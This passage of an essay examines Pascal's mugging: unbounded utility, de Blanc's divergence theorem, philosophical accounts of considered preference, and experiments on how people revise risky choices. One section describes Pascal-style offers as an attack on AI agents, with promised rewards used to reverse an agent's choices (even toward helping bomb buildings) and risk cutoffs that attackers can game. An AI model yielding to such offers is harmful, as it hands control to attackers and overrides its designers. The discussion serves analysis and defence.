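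The prior seems to help at first. A magician from outside our universe is a complicated hypothesis, because a full description has to include the laws of his world and his reasons for making the offer. *Pascal's Muggle* supposes that this description takes more than 332 binary digits, which puts the probability below about 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The expected value of a promised 10¹⁸ days is then close to zero.

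But the mugger can name a bigger number. Let C be the number of bits needed to describe everything else. Writing a number m in binary takes roughly log₂ m more, so the probability is about

2^(−C − log₂ m) = 2^(−C)/m.

If the program then produces m² happy days, it contributes (2^(−C)/m) × m² = 2^(−C) × m to the expected total. If C is 332, the contribution is about one day when m is 10¹⁰⁰, ten days when m is 10¹⁰¹, and grows without limit as m increases. (The program also needs a few bits to mark where the number ends, but these don't change the result.) *The trouble with unbounded utility functions (work in progress)* uses a similar calculation to show that expected utility diverges. With numbers that have short descriptions, such as 3^^^^3, the contribution becomes large much sooner.

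### De Blanc's theorem

The mathematician Peter de Blanc proved a more general result. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, treats the world as an unknown function that takes a whole number, the agent's action, and returns another, the result. He makes these assumptions:

- The agent has tried only finitely many actions, and gives a positive probability to every computable function that fits the results so far.
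- Some computable formula gives a positive floor below which these probabilities never fall.
- The agent's utility function is unbounded, and its absolute value is always at least as large as some unbounded computable function.

Under these assumptions, the expected utility of any untried action is undefined. De Blanc lists all the programs in order and defines B(x) as the largest number that any of the first x programs returns for a given action. B is related to the "busy beaver" numbers, which grow too fast for any program to calculate, and it exceeds every computable function infinitely often. The probabilities have a computable lower bound, so they can't shrink fast enough to offset this growth. For infinitely many hypotheses, probability times utility is therefore at least 1 in absolute value, which means the sum can't converge. A computable utility function thus always has well-defined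 expected utilities under such a prior if it is bounded, and never does if it is unbounded.

This is worse than being easy to mug, because the agent has no reason to prefer paying to keeping the wallet, or to prefer any other action it hasn't tried. The sums it would need to compare don't exist. Someone who accepts the assumptions therefore can't say that the rule requires Pascal to pay. A real machine could get a definite answer by considering only a finite list of hypotheses, but its choice would then depend on where the list stopped, and the largest promises on the list might outweigh everything else.

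De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extends the result to agents that act and observe repeatedly. If utility has no upper limit, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If utility has no lower limit either, expected utility is always undefined. Utility here depends only on what the agent perceives, which de Blanc compares to caring about your perception of your family instead of your family. He suggests several ways to avoid the problem, including utility that depends on more than perceptions, utility that no program can compute, and a smaller set of hypotheses. He thinks the simplest may be to bound utility.

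Another option is to divide each hypothesis's probability by the utility it predicts. The sum then converges, and the theorem doesn't apply because these probabilities have no computable lower bound. But the agent's beliefs would then depend on its goals. A machine built to make paperclips and one built to make staples would disagree about how many paperclips there are likely to be, even if they had the same evidence.

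Hanson's leverage penalty has a more principled basis, since few people can decide the fate of many others. However, commenters on XiXiDu's post noticed that it works only if the things at stake could have been making the decision. The penalty would not protect a machine offered a vast number of paperclips, because no paperclip could have made the decision instead.

### Taking over an artificial agent's decisions

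Razdan, in *Bounding the Long Tail*, treats Pascal-style offers as a security flaw in artificial agents. Suppose an action would lower an agent's utility by 1,000 units, and an attacker promises a reward for doing it. If the agent gives the promise a probability of 10⁻¹², any reward above 10¹⁵ units makes the action worthwhile. The attacker gives up nothing by making the promise, and can use the same trick to reverse the agent's choice between any two options. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* observes that a mugger could ask such an agent for almost anything, including help with bombing buildings.

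Razdan says this amounts to rewriting the agent's utility function. Strictly, the function stays the same, and the agent gives in because it still follows that function. But the practical danger is that the attacker now controls what the agent does.

Razdan's main remedy is to ignore any hypothesis less likely than a serious failure in the agent's own reasoning, which has a probability of perhaps 10⁻¹⁰ in a well-built system. He argues that a malfunction always better explains evidence for anything less likely. This can't be right as a general rule, because in a fair lottery with a trillion tickets, each ticket has a 10⁻¹² chance of winning, yet we rightly believe a news report of the winning number. A malfunction could produce any report, so it doesn't make a report of that particular number likely.

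The cutoff also gives attackers something new to exploit. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* imagines a friend who treats any chance of 1 in 20 or less as zero. You offer to roll a twenty-sided die, pay him a penny if it lands on 1 to 19, and take a "bazillion dollars" from him if it lands on 20. He accepts, because by his rule he can't lose. An attacker could similarly pay Razdan's agent a small sum to run a risk of disaster just below 10⁻¹⁰, and then do it again. Razdan answers a related worry about nuclear meltdowns by saying that most catastrophic risks are far more likely than the cutoff, and that specialists can use a different threshold for the rest. But an attacker can choose the size of the risk so that it falls below the cutoff.

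Razdan also suggests that a committee of independent agents could use a lower cutoff than a single agent, since most of its members are unlikely to fail at once. The committee could then consider smaller risks, but also smaller chances of reward. A single agent with a cutoff of 10⁻¹⁰ would refuse a mugger whose promise has a 10⁻¹⁶ probability of being kept, but the committee might pay.

A ceiling on utility limits the damage more directly, since no promise can be worth more than the ceiling. Razdan recommends a ceiling but objects that requiring one seems ad hoc, because a machine built to make paperclips might place no limit on the value of making more. But designers choose what the machine values. If they give it a utility function with no ceiling and it hands their money to a mugger, it has followed that function and overridden their wishes.

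## What makes a preference considered?

A machine that hands its designers' money to a mugger has clearly overridden the designers' wishes. Pascal's case is harder because he wants both to keep his wallet and to have the happy days the mugger promises. Philosophers and economists have tried to define more exactly when a preference survives information and careful reasoning, and whether his refusal qualifies depends on which definition is used.

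### Wanting a desire to move you

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that people differ from other animals in caring which of their desires they act on. Course notes from Pomona College define his terms. A *first-order desire* is a desire to do something, such as smoke. A person's *will* is the first-order desire that moves them to act. A *second-order volition* is a desire for a particular first-order desire to be one's will.

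A second-order volition requires wanting a desire to move you to act, not just wanting to have it. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who wants to feel his addicted patients' craving so that he can understand them, but doesn't want to take the drug. A donor might similarly want to feel the pull of 10²⁷ lives without wanting that feeling to determine where the money goes.

Frankfurt's best-known examples are three addicts. The unwilling addict takes the drug but wishes he had acted on a different desire, and can meaningfully say that a force other than his own moved him. The willing addict is delighted with his craving, and Frankfurt thinks he takes the drug of his own free will, although he would have taken it even if he had not welcomed the craving. The *wanton* addict has no view about which of his desires should move him to act.

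Frankfurt's unwilling addict, willing addict and wanton all have counterparts in Pascal's mugging. Suppose Pascal keeps his wallet because of a flash of suspicion. If he wishes he had acted on the expected-value calculation instead, the suspicion has overridden his second-order volition. If he is glad to be a suspicious man, the refusal is his own, even if his suspicion was so strong that he could never have paid. If he doesn't care which desire he acts on, he has no second-order volition for either choice to override. Frankfurt thought that wantons could be rational, so a Pascal who calculates expected value flawlessly could still be one.

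People can also be wanton about some desires and not others. *Frankfurt's Theory*, from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, suggests this when it describes an addict as acting wantonly with respect to his addiction. Pascal might have firm views about his temper but none about whether tiny probabilities should move him. Most people who have never had such an offer probably have no view about tiny probabilities either.

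The reverse charge fits this framework well, since a Pascal who pays but wishes that multiplications didn't move him resembles the unwilling addict.

However, a person can have the will they want and still be badly mistaken. Fred, who asked for box A when the diamond was in box B, was happy to act on his desire for box A. A Pascal who thinks a thousand quadrillion is slightly more than a million may be just as happy with his suspicion.

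The philosopher Gary Watson raised a different objection in 1975, which Peeters quotes in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*. Watson asked what gives second-order volitions any special connection to oneself. Pascal may want the arithmetic to move him only because his friends admire people who think that way. He could ask whether he wants to have that wish, and then ask the same about his answer, with no natural stopping point. Frankfurt had said a person can end the series with a decisive commitment. Watson called this arbitrary, and in 1988 Frankfurt conceded that his account of such commitment had been "terribly obscure".

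According to the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, Frankfurt's later articles put more weight on whether a person identifies *wholeheartedly* with a desire. Someone who does has no unresolved conflict about the desire, and so no need to keep questioning it. Someone who is *ambivalent* neither prefers one side nor likes both equally. Yudkowsky, who refused the mugger and was still confused about the lifespan dilemma two years later, may have been ambivalent in this sense. Peeters accepts that Frankfurt's later work stops the regress, but not that it explains what makes someone a person. Wholeheartedness also doesn't make anyone better informed, since a person can be wholehearted because they have never thought about the matter.

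### Adjusting cases and principles

John Rawls described a more demanding process in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He used it to look for principles of justice, but philosophers have applied it much more widely. It starts with a person's *considered judgements*, which exclude any made while hesitant, upset or frightened, or with something to gain. The person then looks for principles that fit these judgements. When a principle and a judgement conflict, the person revises whichever seems less secure, until everything fits. Rawls called the result *reflective equilibrium*.

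A man facing a mugger in a dark alley is poorly placed to make a considered judgement, whether he pays or refuses. Pascal also has something to gain, though that is hardly a fault when the choice is about his own life. Barrett's donor is better placed because he can decide calmly and gains nothing himself.

On reflection, Pascal can keep his principle and decide he should have paid, or keep his refusal and put an upper bound on his utility. He can also conclude that he never believed the 10⁻¹⁶ probability. Scott Alexander would also let him keep the inconsistency. The method doesn't give priority to the principle for being more general or to the refusal for being more strongly felt.

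Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, retell a real case of such an adjustment. The statistician Leonard Savage found that his answers to a version of Allais's problem broke his own axioms. He preferred $500,000 for certain to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $500,000.

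Savage then imagined that each gamble was decided by a draw from 100 numbered tickets. In each pair, 89 tickets pay the same whichever option he picks, so only the other 11 matter. Both choices therefore depend on whether he would swap $500,000 for a 10 in 11 chance of $2.5 million. He found that he wouldn't, so he reversed his second answer and felt that he had corrected an error.

Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with this, but they doubt it was the only correct way to resolve the conflict. Savage had consulted his feelings about a third choice and trusted them more than his feelings about the first two. Someone who most trusted their original answer to the second choice could have reversed their answer to the first instead. Pascal has the same freedom, so if he starts from a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving his child and works towards longer odds, he may accept gambles he would have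 rejected if he had started from the lifespan trader's final offer and worked back.

Critics complain that this method only tidies up a person's prejudices. The usual reply is that *wide* reflective equilibrium also requires considering rival theories and evidence about where the judgements came from. Pascal, for example, would have to consider the experiments on birds and pandas before relying on his feeling about 10¹⁸ days. This does test a person's judgements, but people who apply the test may still disagree, as Wilkinson and Barrett do.

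### What a fully informed Pascal would want

Other philosophers define a person's real preferences by what they would want under ideal conditions. Richard Brandt (1979) called a desire rational if it would survive *cognitive psychotherapy*, in which the person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind. The economist John Harsanyi defined true preferences as those a person would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a good state of mind for choosing rationally.

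Peter Railton (1986) asked what a fully informed version of you would want you to want in your actual situation. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk is hard to digest, so a better-informed Lonnie would want him to want clear fluids. Asking what the informed version would want you to want, rather than what it would want for itself, helps because knowledge changes what people need. For example, someone who knew everything would not need a guidebook, but might well want their ignorant self to buy one.

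If we take "full information" literally, Pascal is no longer gambling, because he knows whether the mugger has magical powers. If the mugger is lying, which is almost certain, Pascal wants to keep his wallet, and if the mugger is honest, Pascal wants to pay. The same reasoning implies that everyone whose house never burned down was wrong to buy fire insurance. To learn anything about Pascal's attitude to risk, we have to give him every relevant fact except how the gamble turns out.

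He would then learn that 10¹⁸ days is about 200,000 times the age of the universe, and that a 10⁻¹⁶ chance is about the chance of correctly guessing which second someone has picked from the last 317 million years. Brandt's therapy requires him to picture such facts vividly, which nobody can do. The best substitute is probably to work through smaller cases and trace what each answer commits him to.

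Suppose that Pascal somehow grasps both numbers. Harsanyi thought that a careful reasoner would obey the axioms of expected utility, but those axioms allow a ceiling on utility. So Pascal could no longer refuse because a quadrillion sounds like a million, but he could still refuse because no life, however long, could be worth more than 10¹⁶ wallets to him. If he wholeheartedly wants to act out of caution, his refusal already passes Frankfurt's test, but we can't apply Harsanyi's test because we can't predict how an ideally careful Pascal would feel about risk.

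A defender of full information could reply that there is a fact about what Pascal would want, and we just don't know it. Even if there is, he might pay after reading Wilkinson first and refuse after reading Barrett first. Both preferences would then be informed, and the definition doesn't determine which one is his considered preference.

### If we knew more and thought faster

Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* combines several of these ideas. It proposes that a powerful AI should act on what humankind would want with more knowledge and quicker thinking, if people had also developed further together and come closer to their own ideals of themselves. Knowing more and thinking faster resemble Harsanyi's conditions. Coming closer to one's own ideals is nearer to Frankfurt's view, as another example about Fred illustrates.

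In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to kill Steve because he hates him, and rationalises the decision by saying that Steve is a danger to others. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition, because a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by it. By the same reasoning, Pascal's volition may be to pay if he hopes to become less fearful, or to refuse if he hopes to become harder to talk into things.

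Yudkowsky names three ways in which a volition can be hard to read:

- *Spread* means that we can't predict what the person would want. The two informed Pascals are an example.
- *Muddle* means that the person's wants contradict each other. Pascal's volition is muddled if he would feel robbed after paying and would mourn 99 lost days after refusing.
- *Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as they are now. Fred would agree at once that he wants box B, but might need years of education to accept other conclusions about what he wants.

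The distance between Pascal's current wishes and his extrapolated ones matters most when somebody else claims to know what he really wants. Yudkowsky thinks people are too unreliable, and too fond of interfering, to extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily accept. If the friend, Fred, has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". So telling Pascal that his wiser self would pay doesn't entitle a mugger to the wallet, even if the mugger is right.

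Yudkowsky didn't want an AI to be bound by the same rule, because he thought a genie that granted Fred's fatal wish after a warning would still be killing him. But he wanted distant extrapolations to count for much less as reasons to act than as warnings. If our distant descendants would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, that is a decent reason not to destroy it all, but a poor one for filling our lives with it. On this principle, the distant wish of an unrecognisably wise Pascal would only weakly support giving away his money.

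A later description, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, adds that people should know themselves perfectly and have better self-control. That seems relevant to Pascal, who may not know whether he keeps his wallet out of prudence or fear. But even if he knew his motives perfectly, he would still have to decide which of them he wanted to keep.

### Do unconscious wants count?

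Fred was largely unaware of his hatred, and Yudkowsky left it out because a better version of Fred would disown it. Scott Alexander once went further and wrote that nobody need care what the unconscious wants, because only the conscious mind can be rational and respond to morality. Robin Hanson called this biased and thought it fairer to negotiate a compromise between conscious and unconscious interests.

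Alexander later defended his position by arguing that unconscious urges aren't really preferences. Someone on a diet may feel an urge to eat a cookie, but would press a button that removed the urge. A boy who wants to be an astronaut wouldn't press a button that removed his ambition, because then he would never become one. Alexander also thought it pointless to bargain with something that can't keep its side of a deal, though he saw practical reasons not to suppress every urge.

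Readers pointed out that a person who craves heroin will invent new ways to get it, which looks much more like pursuing a goal than reaching for a cookie does. One reader admitted avoiding advice about procrastination for fear it might work. Alexander conceded that his model was too simple. Another reader argued that our conscious ethical principles are guesses based on unconscious reactions. When a philosopher shows that a principle has a repugnant consequence, people often change the principle, which suggests that the unconscious reaction already had some authority.

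Pascal holds his creed consciously, but his reluctance may be unconscious. If only conscious wants count, and he has never examined his reluctance, then only the creed counts. Hanson's compromise would give the reluctance some weight immediately, but it would also have to give weight to any unconscious excitement about an enormous prize, and it is unclear who would negotiate the compromise.

The disagreement is smaller in practice than it sounds, because Pascal can examine his reluctance and adopt it. He could ask himself whether he would press a button that made him comfortable with paying muggers. If, like the boy, he would refuse because he would lose things he cares about, Alexander has no reason to dismiss the reluctance just because it began unconsciously. If he would gladly press it, his reluctance is more like the urge for the cookie.

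### Subtracting the mistakes

Economists need a practical version of this distinction, because they often judge a policy by how well it satisfies people's preferences, and people's choices conflict. One popular solution is *preference purification*, which means trying to work out what a person would have chosen without errors of reasoning. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, for example, describe these errors as failures of attention, information, cognitive ability and self-control.

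Infante and colleagues discuss a method that Han Bleichrodt and two co-authors proposed for cases such as a doctor choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient. The doctor fits prospect theory to the patient's earlier answers to questions about risky treatments. The doctor then removes probability weighting and loss aversion, treating them as biases, and uses what remains to choose.

Suppose someone who follows Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 formula receives Bostrom's offer. Whether their choice counts as a considered preference depends on which of the formula's departures from multiplying each amount by its probability we treat as mistakes: its weighting of small chances, its loss aversion, or its assumption that a prize's value grows more slowly than its size.

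| What we remove as a mistake | Value of the chance of 10¹⁸ days | Value of the lost wallet | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,200,000 | 2.25 | Pay |
| Probability weighting and loss aversion | 0.69 | 1 | Refuse |
| All three departures | 100 | 1 | Pay |

Bleichrodt's method gives the middle row, in which the purified person keeps the wallet. He would pay if the mugger raised his promise to 1.6 × 10¹⁸ days. But someone who regards the slower growth in value as scope insensitivity would remove the slower growth too, and the purified person would then pay. We can't tell from the formula whether the slower growth is a bias or a taste.

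Infante and colleagues doubt that even the probability weighting is a mistake. People who are told that a chance is 1 per cent will say it is 1 per cent when asked, so they don't hold a false belief. They only choose *as if* they did, compared with someone who maximises expected utility.

Their broader objection is that purification assumes an *inner rational agent*, a flawless reasoner trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. They imagine SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control, but is otherwise like an ordinary man called Joe. In a cafeteria, Joe picks cake or fruit depending on which is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner knows everything about the health benefits of fruit and the pleasures of cake, but if his values don't settle how to trade one against the other, he breaks no rule of reasoning by following Joe's inclination.

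A SuperReasoner version of Pascal would know exactly how small 10⁻¹⁶ is. He would still feel Pascal's desire for more days and his reluctance to waste his money. Greater intelligence won't determine how much a tiny chance should count if Pascal's values leave that open.

Defenders of purification have tried to do without the inner agent. Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, bases purification on structural rationality instead of procedural rationality. Broadly, structural rationality concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, and procedural rationality concerns how they reason. We then don't have to suppose that a perfect Pascal is hidden inside him to say that his creed and his refusal don't fit together.

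But attitudes that don't fit together can often be repaired in several ways. In *The precision fallacy*, Thoma (2026) grants that people ought to satisfy the axioms of expected utility but argues that purification can still fail. The axioms require people with vague attitudes to make those attitudes precise, but don't determine how. Someone whose choices in Allais's problem violate the axioms could become consistent by taking more risks or fewer, and Thoma suspects that often no psychological fact determines which would be truer to them. Pascal may likewise have to choose whether to put a ceiling on his utility, and where, when nothing in his present attitudes favours one option over another.

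### Living with the conflict

In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008; final version 2009), Bernheim and Rangel avoid assuming that hidden true preferences exist. Roughly, they count one option as better for a person than a second only if the person never chooses the second when both are available. *Ancillary conditions* are features of the situation, such as the order of a menu, that may affect a choice but shouldn't affect how we evaluate it. If a person's choices change with these conditions, Bernheim and Rangel accept that the choices give no clear guidance.

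They do set some choices aside. A choice is suspect if the person misunderstood what was on offer, perhaps through inattention, poor memory or a bad forecast. It is a mistake if it contradicts choices made in situations that aren't suspect. Their example is American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left, although they know that traffic comes from the right. We can tell that these visitors didn't mean to walk in front of a car without a theory of their deepest values.

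Pascal's refusal is suspect in this way if he heard "quadrillion" as "million", but not merely because it fails to maximise expected value. Suppose instead that he understands everything, refuses the offer in the alley, and accepts it when it comes by letter. If we treat the setting as an ancillary condition, Bernheim and Rangel's rule ranks neither accepting nor refusing above the other.

We might ask Pascal which of the two decisions he stands by. Bernheim and Rangel point out that his answer is just another choice, made under its own conditions, and that we would need a further choice to justify giving it priority. This is Watson's objection to Frankfurt in economic form. Counting decisions doesn't help much either. If Pascal refuses on 99 evenings and accepts on one, he might have understood the offer only on the evening he accepted.

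The inner-agent objection has much less force against this approach, and Thoma says the approach avoids the fallacy she identifies because it allows for gaps in a person's preferences. But it is least helpful when people's choices conflict most, as they may well do with Pascal-style offers.

### Is there a preference to find?

Gaps may be common, because people seem to construct many of their preferences when asked. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic had students choose between pairs of bets and later put a price on each bet. In one pair, the first bet offered a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1, and the second offered a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. Students often chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the one with the bigger prize. People seem to focus on the odds when they choose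 and on the amount of money when they name a price.

Owning something can change its value too. Infante and colleagues describe an experiment in which students who had just received a coffee mug typically wanted $7.12 to give it up, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Neither price is clearly the mistake. Pascal is reluctant to exchange his wallet for a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of 10¹⁸ days, but if he already owned a magical ticket with that chance, he might also be reluctant to exchange it for a wallet.

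The students knew what coffee mugs and dollars were like, but nobody has lived for 10¹⁸ days, and most people have never considered what they would give for the chance. *Model Uncertainty, Pascalian Reasoning and Utilitarianism*, a LessWrong post by multifoliaterose, considers the suggestion that people care less about each additional being because of their values and not only because they can't grasp the numbers. It argues that one must still say how quickly their concern declines, and that any answer seems somewhat arbitrary. A commenter thought that people should mostly stop describing themselves as having utility functions, because they are too inconsistent and confused for the description to fit.

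People do have some settled preferences about Pascal-style gambles. Almost everyone would trade a wallet for a 1 in 10 chance of a long and happy life, and almost everyone would refuse to trade a good life for a 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of a longer one. A preference that someone constructs can also be a good one if they take time over it and check it against cases like these. Bostrom's mugger asks his questions in an order that gives Pascal little chance to do that.

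Pascal may well have no preference about a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of 10¹⁸ days until the mugger makes him form one. In that case, neither refusing nor paying overrides what he wants. He could still form a considered preference by the next morning, and if he refused, he can change his mind and pay the next time he gets such an offer.

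## How can one tell whether a refusal expresses a value or a heuristic?

If Pascal still refuses the next morning, he may have thought the offer through or may only be repeating himself. Researchers have been trying to distinguish the two since the 1960s by showing people that their choices conflict with a principle and letting them revise. Most of the experiments used versions of the problem with which Allais caught Savage in such a conflict, and none involved odds anywhere near 10⁻¹⁶.

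### Changing the choice or dropping the principle

People choose *the Allais way* if they take a certain prize over a riskier gamble, but switch to the riskier gamble once both prizes are unlikely. Savage chose this way at first, and the pattern violates the independence axiom.

MacCrimmon (1968), in *Descriptive and Normative Implications of the Decision-Theory Postulates*, tested 38 business people. After making their choices, they read two written answers, supposedly from other participants, one defending independence and the other defending the Allais choices. Each person had to say which answer they preferred and why. MacCrimmon then interviewed everyone, and people moved towards independence during the interviews. Mongin (2019), who reviews these early experiments, notes that participants may have mistaken the experimenter's explanation of the question for an argument.

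Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky left out the interview in their 1974 study. Their 29 participants chose, read an argument for the opposite answer, and chose again. In the final round, 17 of the 29 made the Allais choices. The researchers then asked 39 other people to rate both arguments before choosing. They tended to rate the argument for the Allais choices higher, but then mostly made the choices that independence requires. According to Mongin, Slovic and Tversky couldn't reconcile their two results and drew no conclusion.

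A later replication of the first experiment paid 147 people according to their choices. Of the 60 who had broken the axiom, 32 switched to obeying it after reading an argument in its favour. But of the 87 who had obeyed it, 31 switched to the Allais choices after reading an argument for them. Overall, 61 people broke the axiom after reading the arguments, compared with 60 before. Each argument persuaded many people, so a revision after hearing only one side is weak evidence of what somebody values.

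People can also revise their choices without hearing an argument. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2021) gave 596 Cornell students hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. They asked some questions in more than one form, pointed out conflicts between a student's answers, and let the student reconsider. On average, the new answers fitted almost all the axioms better. This suggests that many of the conflicts were slips, although some students may have removed a conflict only because it had been pointed out.

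### Testing the pressure to agree

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, measured that kind of pressure by including rules nobody should want. They first showed 110 people, mostly Ohio State undergraduates, a series of rules for choosing between gambles with prizes of up to $30. For each rule, people could let it determine a choice or choose for themselves. Six of the rules were standard axioms, including transitivity and independence. Six others reversed them. Under reversed transitivity, for example, someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer C to A.

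In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, about 85 per cent of participants adopted each standard axiom, and only about 10 per cent adopted each reversed one. Participants then chose between gambles, and those who had adopted an axiom broke it about as often as those who hadn't. When someone's choices conflicted with an axiom they had adopted, the researchers showed them the conflict and let them change their choices, drop the axiom, do both, or leave everything as it was.

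Across the six standard axioms, people changed their choices to fit the rule in 47 per cent of conflicts, dropped the rule in 13 per cent, and left 37 per cent unresolved. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by the person's own standards. But the results for independence are much weaker, especially in an online version with 500 people.

| Rule | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
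|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence, laboratory | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Reversed independence, laboratory | 29 | 24% | 28% | 38% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Reversed independence, online | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% |

(In the remaining cases, people changed something but still broke the rule.)

Among online participants, people who had adopted the reversed rule were as likely to change their choices to fit it as others were to change theirs to fit independence. Many of those who changed their choices to fit independence may therefore have been deferring to the rule they were shown. People with below-average scores on a test of careful reasoning were about twice as likely to change their choices as to drop independence (36 versus 17 per cent). Those with above-average scores were about equally likely to do either, which we would not expect if better reasoning made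 independence more convincing.

Transitivity did much better in the laboratory. People changed their choices to fit it in 66 per cent of 41 conflicts and dropped it in 5 per cent, and nobody changed their choices to fit the reversed version. The lifespan trader can approve of every trade and still reject the final gamble only if he gives up transitivity. Given these results, most people in his position would probably want to change one of their answers.

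The conflict doesn't determine which answer to change, so we have to ask the person. *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2020) discusses a test from the decision theorist Itzhak Gilboa. He calls behaviour rational for a person if they don't wish to change it after seeing it analysed. Pascal's refusal would pass if he saw that he was giving up 99 expected days and still wanted to keep his wallet.

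He might pass Gilboa's test out of stubbornness, though, or fail it to please whoever explained the analysis. So it helps to ask for more than one decision.

### Eight ways to question a refusal

We can learn more about a single refusal by changing the offer in ways that should matter under one explanation and not under another.

1. *Separate belief from value.* Replace the stranger with a source the person trusts, and use odds they can check. A machine could pick sixteen random digits, for example, and award the prize to anyone who guesses them all, which has a probability of exactly 10⁻¹⁶. Someone who accepts this offer was probably refusing the mugger because they doubted him.

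2. *Hold the odds fixed and vary the prize.* Someone may refuse 10¹⁸, 10³⁰ and 10¹⁰⁰ days alike because their utility has a ceiling, because they round 10⁻¹⁶ to zero, or because the three numbers sound the same to them. It therefore helps to repeat the question at better odds, such as 1 in 10,000, and see whether a larger prize changes the answer there.

3. *Hold the prize fixed and raise the odds until the answer changes.* The worst odds a person will accept show how many wallets the prize is worth to them. A person who turns down an enormous prize even at 1 in 100 may be treating every small chance as none.

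4. *Reword the same odds and amounts.* A 1 in a million chance is the chance of guessing six digits, and very nearly the chance of tossing twenty heads in a row. These questions are most useful close to the odds at which the person's answer changes, because even a small effect of wording can show up there.

5. *Turn the gain into a prevented loss.* Tell the person that the extra days are already theirs but will vanish tonight, and that paying gives them a tiny chance of keeping them. The possible results and their probabilities are the same as before. Wording like this can matter a great deal. When Kahneman and Tversky described two responses to a deadly disease in terms of lives saved, 72 per cent of people chose the safe one. When they described the same responses in terms of deaths, 78 per cent chose the gamble. Weber, in *Effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox*, similarly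 describes the Allais pattern as robust at least for large gains of money presented in the standard way, which leaves open how far it extends to losses.

6. *Split the choice into steps, or pool it into a policy.* *The Noble Savage* (2010) recounts Savage's example of a car buyer who feels like adding a radio because it hardly changes the total price. He then asks himself whether he would pay that much for a radio if he already owned the car. We can split a Pascal-style offer by starting with a good chance of a modest prize and offering a series of swaps for worse odds and bigger prizes, as in the lifespan dilemma. We can pool it by asking the person to decide once for thousands of similar offers.

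7. *State the rule behind the answers and check it on new cases.* Mongin recommends a similar order for experiments, in which people choose, rate general rules, and then face different choices. New cases matter because people can learn an approved answer without understanding it. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1977), in *Behavioral Decision Theory*, mention an experiment whose participants estimated probabilities correctly once they had heard the right answer, but couldn't apply what they had learned when the task changed.

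8. *Ask whether the person endorses being moved by the rule.* This is Frankfurt's question, and it is best to ask it again after a few weeks, preferably through someone who doesn't mind what the answer is. Including a silly rule, as Nielsen and Rehbeck did, helps to reveal a person who endorses whatever they hear.

The table shows what different answers would suggest. No row settles the matter alone.

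| Question | Suggests a belief about the offer | Suggests a shortcut | Suggests a value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known odds and an honest source | The person accepts | The person still refuses | The person still refuses |
| A larger prize | It makes the stranger less credible, but not the honest source | It makes no difference at any odds | It matters until the person has as much as they want |
| Better odds | The person needs much better odds from the stranger than from the honest source | The person refuses even at 1 in 100 | The answer changes where the prize becomes worth the price to them |
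| Different wording | It matters only if it makes the source seem more or less honest | It changes the answer by a large factor | It makes little difference |
| A prevented loss | It matters only if it makes the source seem more or less honest | The person now pays at far worse odds | The person pays at about the same odds |
| Small steps or a policy | The person accepts either from an honest source | The person accepts every step but rejects the result | The person stops about where the earlier answers imply |
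| A stated rule | "He is probably lying" | The rule fails on new cases | The rule predicts the new answers |
| Endorsement | The person would pay if sure that the offer was genuine | The person wishes they had decided differently | The person is glad to have refused |

Suppose somebody refuses a single wager at odds of 1 in 1,000 but would accept a pool of ten thousand such wagers. They may have refused the single wager because they ignored how the chances add up, or because they want a good chance of winning something. Only the second reason is a value, and asking them to state their rule should help show which reason they had.

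### Joan and the sixteen digits

Joan is a hypothetical retired bookkeeper with about 30 years to live. Like Bostrom's Pascal, she says each extra happy day is worth as much as the last, and she values the contents of her wallet at one happy day. The mugger offers her 10¹⁸ happy days, and she keeps her wallet.

She puts the chance that he can deliver at 10⁻²⁰, which makes the offer worth a hundredth of a day to someone who maximises expected days. Her disbelief alone would therefore justify refusing. To find out whether she has any other reason, we offer the same prize through the sixteen-digit machine. She will stake her wallet on an even chance of three days from the machine, which would be a bad bet unless she thought the machine at least two-thirds likely to pay. She also says it is 90 per cent likely to honour a prize of 10¹⁸ days. But she won't stake her wallet on guessing sixteen digits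 to win that prize, so distrust can't fully explain her refusal.

With the odds fixed at 10⁻¹⁶, she refuses prizes of 10¹⁸, 10³⁰ and 10¹⁰⁰ days. But at odds of 1 in 10,000, she refuses 3,000 days and accepts 30,000. At 1 in 100,000, she refuses 30,000 days and accepts 300,000. She clearly pays attention to both the odds and the size of the prize, at least for prizes of up to a few hundred years.

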